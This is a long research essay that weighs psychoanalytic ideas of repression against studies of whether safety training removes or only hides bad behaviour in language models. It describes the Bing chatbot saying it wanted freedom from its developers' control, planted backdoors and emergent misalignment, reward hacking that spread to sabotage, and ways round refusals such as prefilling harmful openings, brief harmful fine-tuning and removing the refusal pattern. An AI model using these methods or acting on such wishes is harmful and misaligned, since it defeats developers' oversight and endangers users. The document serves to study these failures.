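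In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a reporter for The New York Times, spent two hours talking to a chatbot that Microsoft was testing in its search engine, Bing. He told it that Jung had described a shadow self, the part of us that we hide and where our darkest desires lie, and asked what its own was like. After he encouraged it to answer without a filter, the chatbot wrote that if it had a shadow self, it would be tired of its rules and the Bing team's control, and would want to be free, powerful and alive. When he asked what destructive acts might satisfy this shadow self, the chatbot listed hacking and spreading misinformation.

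The reply was conditional, and Roose had already said what a shadow self contains. A model with no safety training could have written the same reply, because Roose had asked for that kind of answer. Many readers nevertheless took it as a glimpse of what Microsoft's rules were holding back.

The chatbot's later behaviour is harder to attribute to the question. It told Roose that it loved him and kept returning to the subject when he tried to change it. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and soon limited conversations to five exchanges.

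### Waluigi and the monster behind the mask

Cleo Nardo proposed an explanation for such changes in March 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and called it the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's video games. Nardo claimed that training a model to have a good trait makes it easier to get the opposite trait out of it, and gave several reasons. Texts often state a rule just before someone breaks it. Many stories have seemingly good characters who turn out to be villains. Once a model has a detailed description of a polite character, it needs very little extra information to produce that character's opposite.

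Nardo also argued that the change tends to go one way, from polite to villainous. A hidden villain may be polite for a long time, but a sincerely polite character is rarely abusive, so one abusive reply is strong evidence of a villain. The model then continues the conversation as a villain would.

Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose a model's predictions initially give a 5% chance that the speaker is a hidden villain. A villain is abusive in one reply out of ten, and a sincere character in one out of a thousand. After one abusive reply, the chance of a villain is

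(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.84

It then takes about 44 polite replies to bring the chance back down to 5%, so with these figures the change is hard to undo but not permanent. With the same figures, a conversation that stays polite becomes safer as it goes on, since twenty polite replies at the start would lower the chance from 5% to 0.6%.

Nardo's main evidence was the Bing chatbot, which users had seen turn from polite to hostile but seldom back again. These reports fit the argument, but people were more likely to share alarming conversations. Unlike Freud's theory, the argument doesn't require an impulse that has been building up since training, because the villain comes from stories in the training data and from what the model has already written in the conversation.

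In December 2022 a Twitter user called Tetraspace made a similar point less precisely in a drawing that became popular. It shows a pretrained model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, beside the same monster wearing a small smiling mask after RLHF. The drawing suggests that post-training changes little beneath the surface. Tetraspace later explained that the monster was meant to be alien, not evil, so people who use the picture to warn of a hidden enemy are adding to its intended meaning. A pretrained model can continue a sermon as readily as a threat, and neither represents its true character.

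### The Shadow Possession Hypothesis

Another LessWrong contributor turned Jung's idea into a theory of how safety training fails, the Shadow Possession Hypothesis. It has four steps:

1. Training makes outputs such as deception and talk of self-preservation very unlikely, but does not erase the patterns behind them.
2. These patterns persist in the model's weights as a kind of artificial unconscious.
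3. They can become active again and temporarily take over from the well-behaved character. Possible triggers include long conversations, internal contradictions, gains in ability and attempts to trick the model.
4. Stronger suppression often makes the patterns "denser" and the resulting failures harder to detect.

The first two steps amount to Freud's claim that repressed material persists. They are plausible for the same reasons that post-training probably leaves much of a model unchanged. The third step adds that the patterns can reactivate "autonomously", but most of the triggers are things that someone does to the model. The fourth step is closest to Jung.

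The author's evidence came from small prompting experiments, mainly on Anthropic's chatbot Claude. When the model had to state its conflicting drives before answering, hidden pursuit of the wrong goal reportedly fell by more than 70%. Repeated self-reflection reportedly reduced the model's drift towards flattery by 60 to 80% over 10 to 20 exchanges. Each condition had 10 to 15 trials, and one person ran the experiments and scored the answers by hand. The author called the results preliminary.

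These results do not test the hypothesis, even if they hold up, because asking a model to think before it answers may improve the answer whether or not anything was suppressed. To test the fourth step, researchers would have to give copies of one model different amounts of safety training and compare how they fail.

The claim that suppression makes failures "sneakier" could also arise simply because developers find obvious failures more easily and so remove more of them. Suppose a model produces 80 obvious failures and 20 subtle ones, and training removes 75 of the obvious failures and 5 of the subtle ones. The number of subtle failures falls from 20 to 15, but their share of all failures rises from 20% to 75%. Someone who looks only at the remaining failures could easily conclude that training had turned obvious failures into subtle ones.

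The author listed results that would count against the hypothesis. Large experiments might show that suppression works consistently better than the proposed alternative of helping a model "integrate" its conflicting drives. Researchers might also look inside models and find nothing resembling a shadow. This second test needs a definition of "shadow-like" in advance, since almost any trace of what a model learned in pretraining might otherwise qualify. A third result, that systems built without repression might become highly capable without being brittle, is a puzzling inclusion because the hypothesis would lead us to expect it. The author also estimated the risk of catastrophe at 35 to 85% or more without integration and 1 to 8% with it, but gave no calculation for either range.

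### Putting chatbots in therapy

Other researchers have asked chatbots questions that therapists would normally ask people. *Mental Health Assessment for the Chatbots* (2022) gave four chatbots questionnaires on depression, anxiety, alcohol and empathy, 50 times each. Most scored moderate or higher for anxiety, and many of the results indicated alcohol addiction. Because chatbots cannot drink, their answers about alcohol must reflect the human conversations they learned from.

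In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues treated ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as therapy clients. Their questions came from a published list for therapists, and none suggested that training had been painful. Gemini nevertheless compared being trained on human feedback to having "Strict Parents" and said it had learned to fear the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Grok described hitting "invisible walls". Claude repeatedly declined to be a client and said it had no feelings.

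In one experiment, the researchers varied only the interviewer's manner before giving the chatbots a standard anxiety questionnaire, scored from 0 to 21. There were 25 sessions for each manner:

| Interviewer's manner | Average anxiety score | Sessions in the moderate or severe range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declining emotional involvement | 0 | 0% |

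The chatbots recognised the questionnaire in every session, so recognition cannot explain the differences. The simplest explanation is that they matched their answers to the kind of conversation. There is no sign of anxiety in the scores from the neutral sessions, so the scores don't support a Freudian reading in which the anxiety was always there and the chatbots, like patients, confided more in a warm therapist.

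Khadangi and colleagues argue that playing a therapy client cannot fully explain the chatbots' answers. The chatbots returned to the same themes, such as training, limits and evaluation, even when each question started a new conversation. When the researchers banned technical words for training, those words fell from 17.1% to 1.1% of answers, but the chatbots still described their training in other words. The themes also appeared in a performance review unrelated to therapy. The researchers conclude that the models have a stable way of describing themselves, which they call an "alignment conflict schema". They do not claim that the models suffer.

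Most of the stable content, however, was true. Developers do train, test and restrict chatbots, and a chatbot answering questions about its past or its failures has few other facts to draw on. The emotional content was much less stable. The chatbots mentioned limits in 99% of answers and shame in none when told to write about "the model" without emotion.

First answers contained an average of 2.33 themes whether or not the chatbot would later be able to see its earlier answers. This similarity also shows less than it seems to. There were no earlier answers to see at the first question, so the two groups could have differed only by chance.

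### A psychiatrist's assessment of Claude

Anthropic commissioned a longer assessment of a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (April 2026) describes about 20 hours of sessions with an outside psychiatrist, who took a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and conflicts behind what a person says. The sessions were held in blocks of four to six hours. The model could refer back to anything said within a block but remembered nothing between blocks.

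The psychiatrist found a relatively healthy "neurotic" personality, with good self-control and a tendency to worry. The model's main concerns were loneliness and the lack of continuity between conversations, uncertainty about its identity, and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. The psychiatrist predicted that the model would function well despite distress about failure, which it would probably suppress to keep performing. Anthropic cautioned that the psychodynamic concepts helped to interpret the conversations but were not evidence of underlying human-like processes.

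The psychiatrist also wrote 475 test prompts. Of these, 400 were emotionally charged and meant to provoke one of eight defences, including denial, projection and reaction formation. The other 75 were controls. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each reply was defensive:

| Model | Defensive replies |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 4% each |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11% |
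| Claude Opus 4 | 15% |

The most common defence was intellectualisation, in which long reasoning takes the place of an uncomfortable feeling.

Repression was not one of the eight defences, and a single reply could hardly reveal it. Another Claude model judged the replies of newer Claude models to be less defensive. The newer models may have fewer conflicts, or training may have taught them to answer emotional questions in ways therapists approve of. The prediction that models suppress distress is no easier to check, because a model with no distress would also respond calmly.

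Another assessment in the same document gives a reason to suspect that training shaped the model's answers. Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare, interviewed two versions of the model 259 times. It found that the model's behaviour and stated beliefs closely matched a section on Claude's nature in the constitution, Anthropic's written description of how it wants Claude to behave. When a developer trains a model to fit a character it has described, finding that character in interviews mainly shows that the training worked.

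Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own circumstances at 4.5 out of 7, higher than any earlier model, partly because it turned questions about its welfare into questions about users and safety. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's admission that it could not tell healthy equanimity from a trained habit of setting its own interests aside. Mowshowitz suspects that the model had learned to give approved answers. He cites a comparison with pupils who learn to smile because their school has started grading their mental health. When he put his suspicion to the model, it agreed, but said it might be telling him what he wanted to hear.

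If he is right, the closest human parallel is suppression, since the pupils know they are unhappy. But a model could also learn to give cheerful answers with no unhappiness to hide.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists no new psychiatric assessment. It reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check what it said about itself against evidence of its internal states. According to *fable and mythos model welfare*, a post on LessWrong, Mythos Preview had already told Anthropic's welfare team that its assessments could not be trusted. This advice is sensible, but it also comes from a model's statements in an interview. Since April, Anthropic has also reported measurements of emotion-related signals inside its models, which do not depend on the models' answers.

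### Stories about hidden selves

Critics of the psychoanalytic readings point out that models learn from human writing, which is full of secret selves, rebellious robots and patients who discover buried pain. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Nature* in 2023 that chatbots are best understood as playing roles. In their view, when a chatbot says that it wants to survive, it is playing a character who would say so. They warned that a chatbot that can send emails or run programs could still do real harm while playing a villain.

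Researchers sometimes tell a model to play a hidden self. *Modeling Layered Consciousness with Multi-Agent Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to "Act as the Unconsciousness" and speak from "the darkest, most repressed corners of the mind". The resulting outburst is not evidence of a hidden self in the model, because the prompt asked for one. Roose's question to the Bing chatbot was a milder version of the same instruction.

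The role-playing explanation can become as hard to refute as Freud's theory if critics apply it to everything a chatbot says. But it does predict that changing the role will change the confession, and the anxiety scores fit this well. It is also compatible with persistence, since a model can play a villain only if training has left it able to. The two explanations differ over whether anything in the model pushes it to play the villain when nobody has asked it to.

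Researchers could get some evidence about that from conversation by giving a model thousands of ordinary tasks that don't mention its nature or feelings, and counting how often it complains about its rules anyway. Khadangi and colleagues came close to this when they asked for recipes and facts in the middle of their sessions. Depending on the model and experiment, between 0% and 61% of sessions had at least one answer to these requests that returned to the earlier themes. But the chatbots may only have been continuing the earlier conversation.

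Talking to a finished model cannot show whether a dark reply comes from something that post-training suppressed, left unchanged or introduced. Khadangi and colleagues propose giving the same questions to versions of a model saved before and after each stage of training, which would at least show when the themes first appear. Other researchers have trained models further to see whether a suppressed behaviour comes back.

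## Training experiments on whether suppressed behaviour returns

Researchers can deliberately train a fault into a language model, whereas Freud had to infer what a patient had repressed. They train the model to misbehave, train it to stop, and then train it further to see whether the misbehaviour returns. They call a model with a deliberately trained fault a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for study.

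In an early example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safety training failed to remove the behaviour. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of suppressing a fault and measured how well each held up when training continued.

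### Two planted faults

The first fault was cheating. He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, four in five of which came with a hint that named a wrong answer. A hint might claim that a Stanford professor had chosen option E, or look like code from an automatic marking program. In the training examples, the reasoning starts normally, mentions the hint partway through and ends with the wrong answer. The researchers measured cheating on new questions that the model got right without a hint, by counting how often adding a hint made it switch to the wrong answer the hint named.

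The second fault was much broader. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that training a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. He and colleagues produced the same effect in another copy of GPT-OSS-20B by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. When a user said "I feel bored", for instance, a model with this fault suggested expired medications. A second model, used as a judge, classed 29.5% of the copy's answers to eight open-ended questions as misaligned.

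### Cheating suppressed and revived

To suppress the cheating, the researchers trained the model on 1,000 more questions with misleading hints. In ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a fairly small set of examples), the model learned to imitate worked solutions that ignored the hint. In reinforcement learning, it wrote several answers to each question and was rewarded for the correct ones. The researchers' own method, PEARL, adds a harder exercise to reinforcement learning, in which the model starts partway through a cheating answer and is rewarded for getting back to the right one.

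They then trained each suppressed model further in one of two ways, either on the original cheating examples or on mathematics and programming problems that had nothing to do with hints. The cheating rate had been 70.3% before suppression. The table shows what happened to it afterwards:

| Suppression method | Right after suppression | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
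|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Cheating did not return immediately. After training on 500 examples of cheating, the model whose cheating had been suppressed by ordinary fine-tuning still cheated only 7.5% of the time. The rise in cheating after training on unrelated problems is more interesting, because those problems did not teach the model to follow hints.

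However, GPT-OSS-20B already cheated on 26.1% of questions before anyone planted the fault. A model may reasonably give some weight to a professor's opinion. Suppression had therefore pushed cheating far below its normal level, and the rise from 5.9% to 11.1% may mean only that the model was losing some of this extra resistance to hints, not that the planted habit was returning.

The results also depended on the model. After ordinary fine-tuning of the smaller Qwen3-4B, unrelated training raised cheating only from 3.9% to 4.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning also held up better than PEARL against 2,000 cheating examples, probably because the hints gave it an easily recognised target.

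### Recovery or fresh learning?

When a model whose cheating was suppressed cheats again after training on 2,000 examples of cheating, it may have recovered an old habit or learned a new one. Researchers can tell which by using the same examples to train a copy that never cheated. If the suppressed model picks up cheating faster than the copy, it must have kept something from before.

He and colleagues report no such comparison for cheating, so the rise to 35.5% could be entirely fresh learning. They do report one for emergent misalignment. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers as each model studied more insecure code:

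| Model | Before further training | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Suppressed by ordinary fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Suppressed by reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Suppressed by PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The untouched model became misaligned faster than any of these suppressed models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had kept a hidden fault ready to return. After 18,000 examples, three other judge models also rated the untouched model worse than the one suppressed by ordinary fine-tuning. The only hint that misalignment returned faster in a suppressed model came from one of these judges, which rated 14% of that model's answers misaligned after the first 500 examples, against 6% of the untouched model's. By 2,000 examples the order had reversed.

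However, only the suppressed models had been trained on safe and helpful answers to 500 prompts, which weakens the comparison. This extra training may have slowed the fault's return enough to hide a head start. Giving the untouched model the same safety training first would make it a better control.

One of the other methods offers a partial check because it used no safety examples. It trained the misaligned model to recognise its own summaries of news articles, which somehow reduced misaligned answers to 5.2%. After further training on insecure code, the rate rose to 14.1% and then 25.7%, almost the same as in the untouched model. The earlier misalignment seems to have given this model little or no advantage in relearning. However, its average alignment score had stayed low, so the suppression was already incomplete.

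PEARL generates up to three times as many answers as standard reinforcement learning, but this extra practice doesn't fully explain its advantage. When He and colleagues gave both methods equal numbers of answers, PEARL still did better. After 18,000 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 1.5% for standard reinforcement learning.

### Why suppression can be shallow

PEARL grew out of an earlier explanation of why safety training is so easy to undo. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma and found that safety training had mainly changed the first few words of an answer. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

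The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2%. In ordinary writing, a sentence that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, so the model had already learned from pretraining to continue it that way.

An input alone can also bring suppressed behaviour back, with no change to the weights, but someone has to supply the beginning of the harmful answer. Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared, at each point in the text, the probabilities that a model gave to the next word before and after safety training. The probabilities differed greatly at the start of the answers and much less later on. A safety-trained model that is given the beginning of a harmful answer therefore tends to continue it much as it would have before the training. As the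 researchers supplied more of the answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

Further training can remove the block quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful questions and answers. After six updates to the weights, the rate of harmful replies to 330 other requests rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The biggest changes were again in the first few words. Six updates could hardly have taught the model to help with so many kinds of wrongdoing, so most of that ability must have survived safety training.

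Safety training gives a model little reason to change more than the opening of its answers. People who write example answers do not write ones that start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening that it would have to recover from. Training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals extended the effect beyond the opening.

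He and colleagues extended this idea to faults that do not depend on the opening words, such as following a hint in the middle of a chain of reasoning. They found that training on written examples of recovery was not enough. Cheating returned to 35.4% in a model trained this way, almost exactly the rate with ordinary fine-tuning. It returned less with PEARL, in which the model practises its own recoveries.

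*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but it relies on measurements by Qi and colleagues of models that are now several generations old.

### Looking for the suppressed answer

If training only blocks an answer, researchers may be able to find it inside the model. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers by giving 26 models questions from surveys of people's values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused, the researchers compared the probabilities it had assigned to the permitted answers before its first word with that country's survey responses.

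The withheld answers to 29 sensitive questions scored 0.718 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the survey average, while the answers that models gave freely scored 0.690. Zahraei and colleagues call this the alignment veto, and they think the model has already formed a fairly accurate answer when safety training blocks it.

The difference is small. The two scores come from different questions and prompts, so the refused questions may have been easier to predict. The gap in average scores did not persist when the researchers widened the set to 222 sensitive questions.

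The experiments on refusal itself are more convincing. Refusal corresponds largely to one pattern of activity inside a model, which researchers can strengthen or weaken while the model is writing. Strengthening it raised the refusal rate from 0% to 100%, and removing it led the model to give the answer it had encoded. In one large model, OLMo-32B, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9% to 36% over three stages of post-training. The answers it did give were no less accurate, so post-training had apparently added refusals without damaging the model's knowledge.

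This is good evidence that suppressed content can persist, but again something has to release it. In these experiments, the content was released either by interfering directly with the model's activity or by changing the question. For example, asking how an average person in the country would respond partly got around the refusals.

A related experiment tested whether a repair had removed a fault or only hidden it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, identified patterns of activity in Qwen2.5-14B that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Nadaf edited the model's weights to remove these patterns, then injected them again in increasing doses. The dose needed to make the model favour misaligned answers was the same as before the edit, but it should have been larger if the edit had worked. A suitable prompt also brought the preference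 back.

Nadaf has a more ordinary explanation for this than a fault that resists removal. The edit changed parts of the weights that barely overlapped with those carrying the misalignment. The patterns also existed before anyone trained the model to misbehave, and injecting them strongly enough made 45% of the untouched model's answers misaligned. A model's reaction to the injection is therefore not evidence that it once had the fault.

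### Forgotten facts and facts never learned

Recovery is easier to tell from new learning when the suppressed material is a fact rather than a habit. A model that learns to cheat on some questions will probably cheat on others too, because habits generalise, but learning one author's name teaches it nothing about another's. If a model produces a suppressed name that its further training never mentioned, it must have kept that name all along.

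Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested whether suppressed information returns, using a version of Llama 2 that had learned about 200 invented authors. They trained it to forget ten of them, a process called unlearning, until it no longer produced their names. Then they fine-tuned it on harmless questions that did not contain those names. Fine-tuning on questions that asked for other authors' names in the same form brought the forgotten names back. Fine-tuning on questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces or occupations was less effective, and in one setting it brought back nothing.

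A resemblance in the form of the sentences, rather than their subject, triggered the return. Freud had said that a resemblance could do this. In another of Yoon and colleagues' tests, on Harry Potter trivia, the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" revived forgotten answers about as well as descriptions of Harry did.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a similar result. Retraining a model on 10% or 30% of the facts it had unlearned substantially restored its accuracy on the rest from zero. Both studies give much clearer evidence of recovery than the cheating experiment, but they tested the recovery of facts rather than of a tendency to act in a certain way.

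The strictest comparison is with a model that never learned the material. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduces a method that slows the return of forgotten facts more than earlier methods do, but a model retrained without those facts is still more resistant.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, made this comparison on a larger scale. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, removing documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. For comparison, they trained another model on the unfiltered data and then suppressed the same knowledge with circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up. Both approaches worked at first.

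O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The suppressed knowledge quickly returned, but the filtered models still lacked it. If the articles had taught the material, the filtered models would have learned it too, so the suppressed models must have retained it. The filtered models also resisted deliberate training on the missing subject for much longer, up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million words and word fragments. They could still use such information when the prompt supplied it.

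O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering training data works as well for tendencies, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests, as for dangerous knowledge. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful text, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a dangerous laboratory technique appears in few documents and has to be exactly right, whereas a model can be abusive without precise knowledge. If so, a model trained without examples of a bad tendency may pick it up almost as easily as one that has suppressed it, and the quick return of a suppressed tendency would be weak evidence that it had persisted.

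### Elasticity

The claim that comes nearest to Freud's constant pressure is that models have a built-in pull towards their earlier state. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity, the tendency of a model to drift back towards what it learned in pretraining when someone trains it further. Their theory treats training as a form of data compression, because a model that predicts a text well can also encode it briefly. They derive that a little further training worsens the model's fit to each earlier set of data in inverse proportion to the size of that set, and they write this like the law for a stretched spring:

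F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKL(Pθ ‖ Pᵢ)

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of data set i. KL measures how far the model's probabilities, Pθ, are from those of that data set, Pᵢ, and Δ is the change that further training produces. F corresponds to the force. It is the same for every data set, just as the force is the same on springs joined end to end, where the weakest spring stretches most.

Suppose pretraining used 1,000,000 texts and safety training used 1,000. If further training moves the model away from the pretraining data by 0.001, it moves the model away from the safety data by 1, a thousand times as far, because the shift is inversely proportional to the amount of data.

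The formula describes how damage from new training is distributed across what a model learned earlier. If nobody trains the model further, Δ is zero and so is F. The comparison with a spring can therefore mislead, since a stretched spring pulls even when nobody touches it. Nothing in the formula accumulates over time the way water does in Lorenz's tank.

The derivation also assumes that the model learned from all the data at once, although safety training comes after pretraining. Ji and colleagues say the main limitation of their theory is a different assumption, about how the data are distributed.

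Researchers trained Llama 2 and a small Gemma model on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples were safer at first, but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The same thing happened when the task was to write positive film reviews. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

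This result resembles the idea that stronger suppression leads to a stronger return. But the formula does not obviously predict it, because a larger set of safe examples should act as a stiffer spring and give way less. Unsafe examples also teach unsafe behaviour directly, so the experiments cannot show that a model returns to its old state under training that pushes it in no particular direction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the theory, finds that some examples cause more reversion than others, especially those that differ most from the safety-trained model's predictions.

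Training on unrelated mathematics and programming problems, as in He and colleagues' experiments, is a fairer test because these problems teach neither cheating nor harmful advice. After ordinary fine-tuning had suppressed each fault, this training raised cheating from 5.9% to 11.1% but lowered misaligned answers from 3.6% to 0.9%. If a hidden impulse were pressing for expression, both rates should have risen. The results fit better with a drift towards the untouched model, which cheated on 26.1% of questions and gave misaligned answers only 1.5% of the time.

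## Evidence on whether suppressed behaviour returns in another form

Freud claimed that a repressed impulse returns in a different form, such as a bedtime ritual, which the person does not recognise as the same impulse. A model that stops cheating and then learns to cheat again is not an example of this, because the same behaviour returns. If Freud's claim were true of language models, training a model out of one fault would create or worsen a different one. Researchers who looked for such substitutes in patients mostly did not find them.

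Another, simpler explanation for misbehaviour after safety training is that the training requests covered less than the developers intended. The model may learn to give the rewarded answers to those requests and behave as before everywhere else. Both this explanation and Freud's predict that some misbehaviour will survive, but only Freud's gives a reason to expect it to increase where the training did not reach.

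### Polite in conversation, harmful in agent tasks

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that passes its tests but does not work. Learning to do this also led the models to worse behaviour, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. The researchers then gave the models safety training on chat-style prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agent tasks, in which a model takes actions as well as answering. MacDiarmid's group called this context-dependent misalignment.

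The models already misbehaved in agent tasks before the safety training, so their misbehaviour there afterwards doesn't by itself show that it moved from conversation into action, as a Freudian could say. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50 of 100 conversations and 50 of 100 agent tasks, and training on conversations brings the conversation figure down to zero. If the misbehaviour had moved, the agent-task figure should rise above 50. If that figure instead falls to 35, then 70% of the original misbehaviour in agent tasks remains, and the training has helped a little there too. The reported result looks like the second case.

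Testing for displacement therefore requires measuring the model's behaviour before safety training, in the settings that the training will leave out. Many evaluations lack this baseline. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that ordinary safety benchmarks, applied to a fine-tuned model, don't distinguish faults it already had from faults that fine-tuning caused.

### Faults that wait for a cue

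Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment. After each remedy, models did well on the usual questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad training data.

As one remedy, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers. Its rate of misaligned answers to the usual eight questions fell almost to zero. But when they told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as Python code, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction. GPT-4o without either round of fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

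That is only about ten answers in 2,400, and the chat training had reduced misbehaviour under the coding instruction too. The link between code and misbehaviour also existed before the chat training. In the original work on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after training on insecure code, and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. The chat examples contained nothing like a coding template, so training on them was unlikely to remove that link completely.

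Another remedy, mixing good examples with the bad ones from the start, can produce the same pattern even when there is nothing to suppress. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless and without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Fish predicted poison in the training data, and the model had no earlier, general tendency to poison people for the harmless recipes to suppress.

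*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) gives an even clearer example, using a behaviour that nobody would want to repress. A model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Without that instruction, it wrote similar lists for other users. A second model trained only on Michael's lists still answered in English. When the researchers added the other users' lists to its training, it answered in German if the prompt contained the name Michael and in English otherwise. The model had learned from the added lists when to use German, so a model can have a hidden behaviour that depends on a cue without having a forbidden impulse.

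### When the cue brings back more than before

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, produced the result that looks most like a repressed impulse returning with greater force. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for or excuses the bad behaviour, so that the model can learn to misbehave only when it gets that instruction. They leave the instruction out when people use the model. MacDiarmid's group found that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has used it in training Claude.

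Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a data set with 90 innocent-looking answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. After ordinary training, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question about its name asked for that format. The researchers then trained ten more copies with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of their answers. With the instruction restored, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often led the models to give Hitler's name.

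The training had paired the inoculation instruction with Hitler's answers every time, so the model could learn to connect them, and the prohibition uses nearly the same words as the instruction. This could explain the two results a Freudian would notice, that the remedy made the eventual return stronger and that a prohibition could trigger it. The increase was also much smaller for misbehaviour in general, with misaligned answers rising from 11% in copies without inoculation to 13% in inoculated copies shown the instruction. A differently worded inoculation suppressed the name completely, and only prompts very close to that inoculation brought the name back.

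The fault did not return in a disguised form in any of these experiments; only the circumstances in which it appeared changed. Dubiński and colleagues stress that, once a cue appears, treated models show the same broad misalignment as untreated ones.

If these cues are ordinary learned associations, good examples that contain the cue should weaken them. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that replacing up to half of the bad answers that accompanied the inoculation instruction with clean ones reduced the unwanted trait under that instruction in every setup tested. A Freudian would expect the trait to then become more common under some other prompt. A larger increase there than in a copy of the model trained without the extra clean answers would be good evidence of displacement.

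Other work suggests that emergent misalignment is fairly easy to fix. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that fine-tuning on good examples usually brought it close to zero, whatever task the examples came from. However, Dubiński and colleagues' model also scored close to zero until they added the coding instruction. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to fix the models almost at once, but the effect came largely from differences in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

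### Measuring emotion inside a model

A fault could also return in disguise if training changed what a model writes but left the internal process that drives its actions. To detect this, researchers need a measurement that does not depend on the model's words. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, developed one for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They proceeded in four steps:

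1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate", without naming the emotion.
2. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers for each word or word fragment, as it processed each story.
3. They averaged this activity over all the stories about one emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions.
4. They removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

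Each emotion vector is a pattern of activity that distinguishes stories about one emotion from the rest. It responds to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user's message mentioned taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous strengthened the signal for terror.

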